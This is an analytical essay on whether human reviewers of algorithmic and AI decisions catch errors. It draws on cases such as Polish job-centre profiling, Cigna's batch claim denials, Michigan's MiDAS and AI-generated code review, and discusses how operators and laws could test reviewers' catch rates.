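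The 2026 figures are less certain than they look. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and the AI did different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments could explain this.

These averages also give equal weight to errors of the same size, even when some do more harm. A reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse on average could still be worth having if she reliably stopped the few that would do serious damage. Sele and Chugunova's participants did the opposite, but the hotline staff were good at finding children whose risk the system had badly underestimated.

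### Why people miss rare errors

As a model improves, reviewers see it make mistakes less often. Experiments on visual search suggest that this rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

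People who rarely find anything give up searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find. They also miss some targets because, after a long run of "no" answers, they press "no" out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that people still often missed some kinds of rare targets, even when they could correct themselves.

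The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Applied to a reviewer of AI outputs, the figures from Wolfe's first experiment would mean the following:

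| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors missed | Outputs checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 160 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 143 |

A tenfold improvement in the model cuts the errors that get through only about fivefold, and each error caught takes about twelve times as much checking.

Checking a model's work differs from looking for objects in pictures, so the exact figures won't apply. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, according to In-Mind, which cites research by Rieger and colleagues (2025). Repetition may add to the problem. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

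If people miss more errors when errors are rare, many experiments overstate how well reviewers catch them at work. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and radiologists using a real system that errs once in a hundred cases may be even less watchful. But a radiologist with a real patient has more reason to be careful.

When a model is more accurate, a reviewer also has to raise fewer false alarms for her review to improve the results. Suppose she checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and corrects half of the wrong ones. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, she corrects 50, so she improves the total only if she reverses fewer than 50 of the 900 right ones, a false-alarm rate below about 5.6%. If only 2% are wrong, she corrects 10, and her false-alarm rate has to stay below about 1%.

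When errors are rare, people raise fewer false alarms, but only because they become more reluctant to object at all, so they also miss more errors. The limits of 5.6% and 1% assume that a false alarm and a missed error do equal harm. If wrongly approving a payment does ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, the reviewer in the second case could block up to about 10% of correct payments before her work did more harm than good.

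## What happens to human review inside organisations?

In most experiments, participants have plenty of time and lose nothing by disagreeing with the system. An office worker usually has a queue of cases, a manager who counts how many she finishes, and a form to fill in if she rejects the system's result.

Suppose a benefits clerk has to get through 80 cases a day. Agreeing with the system takes five minutes, while overriding it takes fifteen because she has to write down her reasons. If she agrees every time, she finishes in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the system is wrong in one case in ten and she corrects all eight errors, she needs eight hours. Her employer then raises the target to 100 cases. Agreeing with everything would now take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Nobody has told her to stop checking, but she has to spend less time on each case, and every override puts her another two cases behind.

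### A written reason for every change

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, that determined what help they could apply for. About a third got profile III, which excluded them from most programmes. The software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information. Eight of these, such as age and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. A counsellor entered the rest during an interview by choosing from lists of fixed answers. The counsellor could change the resulting profile if it seemed wrong.

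Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, and that about half of the counsellors had never changed one. Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification that the ministry could check. A highlighted message also reminded them that the system recorded every change.

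Counsellors also had very little time. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less. Job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor.

A low override rate, like a high approval rate for permission prompts, proves little on its own. But Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that this system's data were unreliable and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. Such a formula is unlikely to have been right 99.4% of the time.

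The 0.58% also leaves out much of counsellors' influence, because they could affect the profile through the answers they entered. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin research institute, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

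Counsellors had to give written reasons for an override, which the ministry could check. They may therefore have shifted some of their judgement to the interview, where the ministry could not check it. Unemployed people could not check it either. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers, some people never learned which profile they had, and nobody could appeal.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, got the system's interview questions published, but the scoring rules became public only after a court ruling. The ombudsman challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which found that it violated data protection standards. The government then withdrew it.

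Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on human oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies, organisations, professional norms and technology around them. The Polish case supports her argument, because even a counsellor with no automation bias would have had the same queue and the same green warning.

Prison staff in Catalonia also rarely disagree with their algorithm. RisCanvi, in use since 2009, rates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and its rating can affect decisions about temporary leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the result in only 3.2% of cases. As in Poland, though, the staff assess the prisoner themselves and enter most of the information behind the rating. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may already have recorded that view in her answers,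 so she may agree with the result because she trusts the algorithm or because it has repeated her own opinion. The 3.2% figure is consistent with either explanation, and it doesn't show how often staff should have disagreed.

### Denials signed in batches

The American insurer Cigna gave its reviewers far less time. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that internal company records showed Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients have brought a class action against Cigna over the tool used for these denials.

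The tool compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or treatment acceptable. It set aside the claims that did not match, and a doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature had a legal purpose.

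At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. To question a denial, a doctor would have had to take it out of the batch and open the file, which would have taken perhaps a hundred times as long as approving the denial. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster, and pointed out that it applied only after patients had received their treatment. The tool therefore did not stop anyone from getting care, but it could leave them with the bill.

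The time per case at Cigna is much easier to interpret than the Polish override rate. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have caught any errors the tool made by examining the cases.

### Staff took part, and thousands of wrong accusations still went out

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system, MiDAS, in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

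After lawsuits and complaints, the state reviewed the accusations made up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 accusations MiDAS had decided alone were wrong, as were 44% (about 9,900) of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. An earlier review of about 22,000 automatic decisions had found that 93% were wrong.

These figures don't show that staff caught about half of the errors. If staff had received the same mix of cases that the system decided alone, 85 of every 100 accusations would have been wrong before review. To reduce the share of wrong accusations to 44%, staff would have had to drop about 73 of those 85 and none of the 15 correct ones. That would be a catch rate of 86%, higher than most reviewers achieve in experiments.

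More likely, staff received different cases. The automatic findings probably included more claimants who never saw the questionnaire and so had no chance to explain themselves. If 44% of the cases were already wrong when they reached staff, the staff may have caught none of the errors. The totals also don't show how long staff spent on each case or what consequences they faced for dropping an accusation. But accusations were wrong nearly half the time even when staff were involved, so staff involvement did not make them trustworthy.

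Staff also started with cases that the software had already marked as possible fraud. To clear a claimant, they needed an explanation, which was often missing because the claimant had not replied. A reviewer can then examine the file carefully and still have no grounds to override the system.

### Twice as much code for each reviewer

The three government systems and Cigna's tool made or recommended decisions about people. Review can also become less thorough when the work is technical and the reviewers are experts in it.

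*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

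Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. The table applies the company's percentages to an invented starting volume of 1,000 pull requests a month.

| What happened to the pull request | Share before | Share in 2026 | Number before (of 1,000) | Number in 2026 (of 3,100) |
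|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 890 | 2,110 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% | 190 | 2,600 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers with twice the load probably did not read everything as carefully as before, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

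The target may have added to the pressure. It was measured in merged changes, so a reviewer who sent one back reduced or delayed a colleague's figure, and any faults she found did not count towards the target.

Some evidence is more reassuring. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that people were no less likely to review those labelled as AI-written. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled pull requests and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. They therefore did not give AI code less scrutiny than other code, but they had too much of both to review.

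### What flat merge and revert rates show

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. It would probably have risen if weaker review had let a lot of bad code into the product. Developers were also about as likely to follow an AI-written change with a new feature as with a bug fix. He and colleagues reasonably take these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

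An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that review still works. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. Suppose that 2% of merged changes used to contain a serious fault, and developers noticed and reverted 15% of those. Reverts would then make up 0.3% of changes. If the faulty share rose to 3% and developers reverted only 10% of those, reverts would still make up 0.3%, even though 50% more faults were reaching the product. Developers may also fix a fault with a small edit instead of a revert, or discover a security hole only years later.

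Even if quality did stay the same, the reason could be that the AI reviewers successfully replaced the people, that the AI wrote better code, or that human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. In the last case, the company lost little by cutting back on human review, but its earlier review had also been less useful than it seemed.

The merge rate is even weaker evidence. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, although the share of changes not merged rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. Reviewers might have rejected more bad code, or developers might have abandoned more of the AI's attempts before anyone reviewed them. If the rate had stayed at 91%, it would be just as hard to interpret, because reviewers who approve everything produce a high rate whether the code is good or bad.

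He and colleagues call the company an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so the rise in output may be larger than elsewhere. Reviewers at a company with a smaller rise might cope better. However, this company employed people who could have recognised bad code, and a third of its changes still went through without any of them looking at the code.

### Green's case against relying on human review

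Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such failures are a reason to stop treating human review as a safeguard in itself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

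Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. A nominal reviewer is enough to satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and they often don't. American judges who saw risk scores for defendants awaiting trial often overrode recommendations to release them, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police who checked matches from a live face recognition system believed three times as many were correct as actually were. Requirements for "meaningful" review usually mean giving reviewers the authority to override the algorithm, an explanation of it and an instruction not to rely on it too much. Green finds little evidence that any of these reliably improves decisions.

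Green adds that judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially when the system is more accurate than its reviewer.

Green's second objection is that the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable. Officials who would never let an algorithm decide alone feel safe once a person has to approve the result, even if that person changes nothing. The agency can then praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they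 compare to the environmental claims companies make to look green.

If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent human corrections, Green's advice is to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Staff at the Allegheny County hotline caught many of the system's errors, as Green acknowledges, so the first objection is too strong if it means that people can never do this. The evidence does support the weaker claim that nobody should assume reviewers will catch errors without testing whether they do. The second objection needs only this weaker claim, because if an agency has no evidence that its reviewers catch errors, their presence is no reason to approve the system.

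### Evidence before adoption

Green therefore wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to publish a report on two questions before adopting an algorithm for important decisions.

The first question is whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can decide mostly alone, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

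The second question is whether the proposed reviewers can do their job. The agency or developer would first run experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. It would also need a plan to monitor the reviewers afterwards. None of the 41 policies required such experiments before adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

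This procedure would probably have stopped the Polish system, whose faulty formula and secret scoring rules would have been hard to defend in a public report. It would also have forced Michigan to test MiDAS's accusations before sending them. It applies only to governments, so it would not have constrained Cigna or the software company, though Green thinks much of his analysis also holds outside government.

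A test before adoption can also make human review look too effective, because the backlog hasn't built up yet. If the software company had measured its reviewers in early 2025, it would have found people reviewing 89% of changes, each with half the load they had a year later. Monitoring after adoption may therefore matter more than the initial test. Green's procedure would also require no report from an agency that carried on as before, even if its staff already made slow, inconsistent or biased decisions. Green responds that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes, but his procedure wouldn't require it to make any.

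### What reviewers offer besides catching errors

Defenders of human review can reply that Green judges reviewers too narrowly. A reviewer can also use discretion, take responsibility for the result and give the affected person someone to talk to. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard, even though she finds that European law does too little to ensure the quality of that oversight.

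The strongest argument in this reply is that human reviewers can use discretion. A catch rate measures errors against a known right answer, but many decisions about people have no such answer. A rule that cuts someone's benefit for missing an appointment may work correctly and still be wrong to apply to a man whose mother died that morning. Green explains that public services give staff discretion because no rule can foresee every situation and people expect officials to respond to their circumstances. But he doubts whether this discretion survives once an algorithm is involved. In experiments, judges and others who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else that mattered.

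The Polish counsellors' discretion helped some people and harmed others. One experienced counsellor explained the confusing questions in her own words, which gave people a better chance of an accurate profile than an online form would have. But some of her colleagues made sure that homeless people got profile III, which cut them off from most programmes.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for human review. People affected by a decision benefit when a named official must justify it and can change it. If the official can't realistically change it, she mainly takes the blame in place of the people who chose the system.

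Human contact is valuable even when it doesn't change the decision, because people often find automated decisions dehumanising and want an explanation from someone who has listened. But listening takes time too. A counsellor with four minutes for a whole interview can't do much of it, and a Cigna patient never met the doctor who signed the denial.

The reply therefore supports paying for staff who can meet people and override the system's result, but not having someone approve every case. An agency could let a well-tested system handle routine cases without a signature, and use the time saved for people who object or whose circumstances don't fit the form. If Cigna's doctors had used the 100 hours they spent signing denials for half-hour conversations, they could have spoken to 200 patients, but more than 299,800 denials would still have gone unexamined.

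## How can one tell whether human review is real?

Operators that want to know whether their reviewers catch errors usually look first at the override rate, because the software already records it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, recommends this figure only as a starting point for further investigation. The override rate depends on both the system's mistakes and the reviewers' own, so it cannot show how many errors reviewers miss.

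### Two offices with the same override rate

Reviewers override a result either because it is wrong and they notice, or because it is right and they wrongly reject it. This gives

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. Office A has an accurate system and good reviewers. Office B has a worse system, and its reviewers notice few of the mistakes.

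| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) |
| Wrong ones that reviewers correct | 16 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| Right ones that reviewers change | 5 (0.5% of 980) | 11 (1.2% of 900) |
| Total overrides | 21 (2.1%) | 21 (2.1%) |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 4 | 90 |

Office B would do slightly better with no reviewers, because its reviewers spoil 11 correct recommendations and fix only 10 wrong ones. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the two offices apart.

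The override rate is more useful if the operator also knows how often the system is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. For Office B that is 2.1% divided by 10%, or 21%. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors if it were wrong in 20% of cases, but all of them if it were wrong in 2%.

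An operator can also assess human review by watching how the override rate responds to a sudden change in the error rate. Suppose a faulty update adds two percentage points to the error rate in each office, and reviewers keep catching the same share of errors. Office A's override rate rises from 2.1% to 3.7%, while Office B's rises only to 2.3%. The increase equals the added errors multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so an override rate that barely moves suggests that reviewers override wrong outputs barely more often than correct ones. The scoring fault at the Allegheny County hotline made a comparison of this kind possible.

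A minimum override rate would not help. Hennis suggests that reviewers should override the system often enough to prove that they can. Overrides do prove that, but a reviewer could meet a 2% target by rejecting every fiftieth case without reading it, and would then catch about 2% of the errors.

### Planting known errors

Airport security uses a more direct method called threat image projection. At unpredictable moments, software adds a picture of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to flag it and learns immediately whether they did. The employer knows how many fake threats were added, so it can calculate the share that screeners caught.

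An operator can do the same with an AI system's decisions. The operator takes an old case with a clear right answer, changes the identifying details, attaches a wrong recommendation and puts the case in a reviewer's normal queue. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the software stops the case before anyone gets a letter or a payment. These planted cases are called seeded errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls such tests "mystery shopping" and recommends repeating them regularly.

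If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the interval to 74% to 85%. Either result is precise enough to separate Office A from Office B, but not to rank individuals, because someone who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Fifty seeded errors a month add very little work. An office that handles 5,000 cases a day handles 100,000 in twenty working days, so only one case in 2,000 would be a test. Keeping seeded errors this rare also makes the measurement more realistic, since people catch more errors when errors are common. An operator could plant many more to keep reviewers alert, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while it kept planting them.

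A seeded error is useful only if it resembles the errors the system makes. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors, such as a misplaced comma that multiplies someone's income by a hundred, and 20% of subtle ones. If real errors are half obvious and half subtle, the true catch rate is 57.5%, but a test in which nine out of ten errors were obvious would give a rate of 87.5%. The operator can reduce this problem by copying errors that appeals and audits have exposed, and by having someone outside the review team choose them.

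The operator also has to measure false alarms, since seeded errors show only the catch rate. The tests can backfire. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. Reviewers who expect to lose pay over a missed error may also reject anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but harm people with sound applications. Using the results to change the workload, the training or the system is safer than disciplining the person who missed the error.

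### Deciding a sample of cases again

Planted errors can only test for kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. To find other kinds, the operator can give a random sample of finished cases to a second qualified person, who decides each one from the file without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. A second person who saw either could simply agree with it, as the first reviewer may have done with the recommendation.

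Even a small sample would be enough to distinguish the two offices. Suppose each office rechecks 100 of the recommendations its reviewers accepted. Office A should find no errors or perhaps one, while Office B should find about nine. At fifteen minutes per case, the check would take each office 25 hours.

Measuring the catch rate this way takes far more cases. Only 2% of the cases in Office A are wrong, so the second reviewer would have to decide about 2,500 again to find 50 real errors. Seeded errors therefore take less work for measuring the catch rate when the system is accurate, but re-decided cases are better at revealing unexpected mistakes.

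The first reviewer is not necessarily wrong when the second disagrees, since two careful caseworkers may reasonably differ over whether an illness excuses a missed appointment. A third person can settle some of these disagreements, but others have no right answer. An operator that counted them all as errors would make its reviewers look worse than they are. It helps to report clear mistakes, such as a misread document, separately from differences of judgement.

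The EDPS objects to sampling as a replacement for reviewing every decision, because the harm may already have happened and people outside the sample get no protection. This objection is weaker when sampling is used to measure a review that already takes place. If a sampled decision could do serious damage, the operator could also wait for the second opinion before acting on it. A random sample of 100 might include only five people from a small minority, so the operator may need to sample extra cases from that group and correct for this when calculating the overall error rate.

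Another test shows how far reviewers follow the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests that the cases an algorithm sends for further review should include some people it did not select. For example, staff at a fraud office might confirm fraud in 40% of flagged claims and in 35% of randomly chosen claims made to look flagged. Unless fraud is extremely common, they are following the flag and learning little from the files. As with seeded errors, the office would have to make sure that no real claimant suffered from the test.

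Appeals offer another way to find errors that reviewers let through, at no extra cost. Each reversal may reveal one, but too few people appeal for reversals to show how many errors there are.

### Seventeen seconds a case

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a review can't work. If four reviewers have to approve 5,000 decisions a day and each reviewer has six hours for the job, they have about 17 seconds per case, including the time it takes to open the file.

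If a proper review takes three minutes, the reviewers can complete 480 cases a day. Even if they caught every error in those cases, they would catch less than 10% of all errors unless they knew which cases to pick. The operator would need 42 reviewers to examine every case properly.

How long a review should take depends on the decision, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority sets no minimum. It suggests going through the process with reviewers several times to see how long they usually take. In an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the same photograph shows a driving offence.

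An average review time can hide large differences between cases. Reviewers who average 17 seconds per case might spend five seconds on each of 4,800 cases and more than five minutes on each of the other 200. That could be sensible if the 200 were the riskiest cases, but the operator could then honestly claim only that people had reviewed 200 decisions. The operator should check how review times are spread and whether reviewers opened the documents they needed to read.

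Time records are much better evidence of bad review than of good review. Cigna's reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is clearly too short for a real review. But if a file stayed open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have been on the phone instead of reading it.

### Could the reviewer have caught the error?

When a test gives a poor catch rate, the operator needs to find out why. Both regulators' papers list conditions for real review, and most of them come down to five questions that an operator can test:

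| Question about the reviewer | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Does she have information that the system did not use? | Take cases with known errors and check whether anything she can see would reveal them |
| Does she have enough time? | Time a careful review of typical cases and compare it with the records |
| Is she competent? | Have her decide old cases without the system and compare her decisions with the known answers |
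| Does she have the authority to change the result? | Have her override a test case, and count the extra steps and approvals |
| Can she disagree without a penalty? | See whether reviewers who correctly override more often miss their targets or get worse appraisals |

The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer who can see that he had a dentist's appointment will spot the mistake at once, while one who sees only the clock-in times has no reason to doubt the result.

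Reviewers can have formal authority and still be unable to use it. In another of the Dutch regulator's examples, a manager immediately sees that a performance warning concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to correct the system.

The penalty for correcting a system can also be informal. When Polish job centres introduced their profiling system, a trainer who had helped design it warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The rules allowed staff to make corrections, so an auditor who read only the rules would have missed the problem.

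The EDPS adds the condition that the reviewer must be trying to prevent harm to the people affected. It cites Robodebt, where staff could in theory override the automated debts, but management's targets rewarded the number of debt notices they sent rather than their accuracy. Similarly, an insurer's reviewers could have plenty of time and full authority and still approve wrong refusals if the insurer told them not to decide in the customer's favour too often.

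If the answer to any of the five questions is no, review will probably catch few errors. But five yeses do not prove that review works. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were competent, could disagree freely and had the scan in front of them, yet wrong suggestions still misled them. The questions help to explain a low catch rate, but one still has to measure the rate.

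### What the law requires

Most legal tests of human review concern what the reviewer is able to do, and hardly any concern how many errors she catches.

According to guidelines that the European data protection regulators adopted jointly, an operator can't avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. This test is stricter than requiring a person to be present, but Office B's reviewers might well pass it, because they are allowed to change results and sometimes do.

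Courts and regulators have so far acted mainly where human involvement was minimal or missing. Uber said that its staff had been involved in deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their part was little more than symbolic. In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over accounts that software had blocked for suspected fraud or low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026).

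According to Hennis, Uber says that people are now involved. It is harder to tell whether their involvement is real than whether anyone looked at all. A regulator could find out using the company's time records and a few dozen deliberately planted errors, but the GDPR does not explicitly require companies to test their reviewers this way.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by naming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article only requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, however. A provider might satisfy this with a warning in the manual, but the clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays did so despite having been warned.

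Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias depends partly on working conditions that the operator controls. A provider's warning does not change a target of 100 cases a day, although the operator does have to appoint competent reviewers and support them.

They add that over-reliance will be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased result would have been. This is a serious obstacle for a rejected applicant who wants to show that the reviewer deferred to the machine. It matters less for a regulator that tests the whole office with seeded errors, because the regulator chooses cases with clear answers and doesn't have to establish what anyone was thinking.

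The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026 on what makes human involvement "meaningful" under the new British rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO also looked at how more than 30 employers used automated decision-making tools in recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the ICO found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

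California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses have to follow from January 2027, define human involvement in more detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

An Arizona law addresses the kind of batch denials that Cigna's doctors signed. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025) would originally have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds. The version the Arizona Legislature enacted instead requires an insurer's medical director to review each of these denials individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect on 1 July 2026 and also covers requests for advance approval.

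The provision should rule out signing denials in bulk without opening the files, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require the insurer to measure errors. A director who opened each file for twenty seconds and then agreed with the software could claim to have used independent judgement, and a patient would find it hard to prove otherwise.

| Rule or guidance | What it requires or recommends | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
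|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as regulators interpret it | Authority, competence, all relevant data and real influence | Not explicitly required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of automation bias and the means to oversee the system | Not explicitly required |
| UK law and draft guidance | Influence before the decision takes effect, and authority to change it | Not explicitly required |
| California's rules | Understanding, analysis and authority | Not required |
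| Arizona's law | Individual review and independent medical judgement | Not required |
| Dutch draft guide | Good working conditions, training and monitoring | Recommends testing reviewers with planted errors |
| EDPS paper | Oversight that improves outcomes, with regular outside audits | Recommends measuring how reviewers perform |

The documents that recommend testing reviewers are not binding. The EDPS comes closest to a test based on results by defining effective oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". It also discusses Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

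A law could require operators to test their reviewers with planted errors and report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of errors planted. If it also set a minimum catch rate, operators would have a reason to plant easy errors, so an outside auditor would need to choose them. For an insurer in Arizona, independent doctors might choose 200 wrongly recommended denials a year to be mixed into the medical director's ordinary work.

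## What makes reviewers catch more errors?

An operator whose reviewers miss most planted errors can fix the system, stop counting review as a safeguard, or try to improve the review. There are five main proposals for improving it, and some have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Remedy | How it should help | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge a case before seeing the machine's answer | They form a view the machine has not influenced | Laboratory experiments that disagree |
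| People get fewer and riskier cases | They have time to look properly where errors are likely | A large randomised trial in breast screening |
| The machine gives reasons or a confidence score | Reviewers can see when an answer is doubtful | Laboratory experiments, mostly discouraging |
| A second reviewer judges independently | The second catches what the first missed | Field studies, also in breast screening |
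| The job itself changes | Reviewers have the time and freedom to object | Mostly indirect |

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they can accept the answer. Usually, reviewers decide the case alone before seeing the machine's answer, and can then revise their own.

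In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

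When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient in 8% of answers, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions. Forcing helped a lot, but wrong advice still made people much less accurate.

Across all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56% and 57% correct). These averages imply that forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct instead of 72%. Forcing is therefore most useful where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

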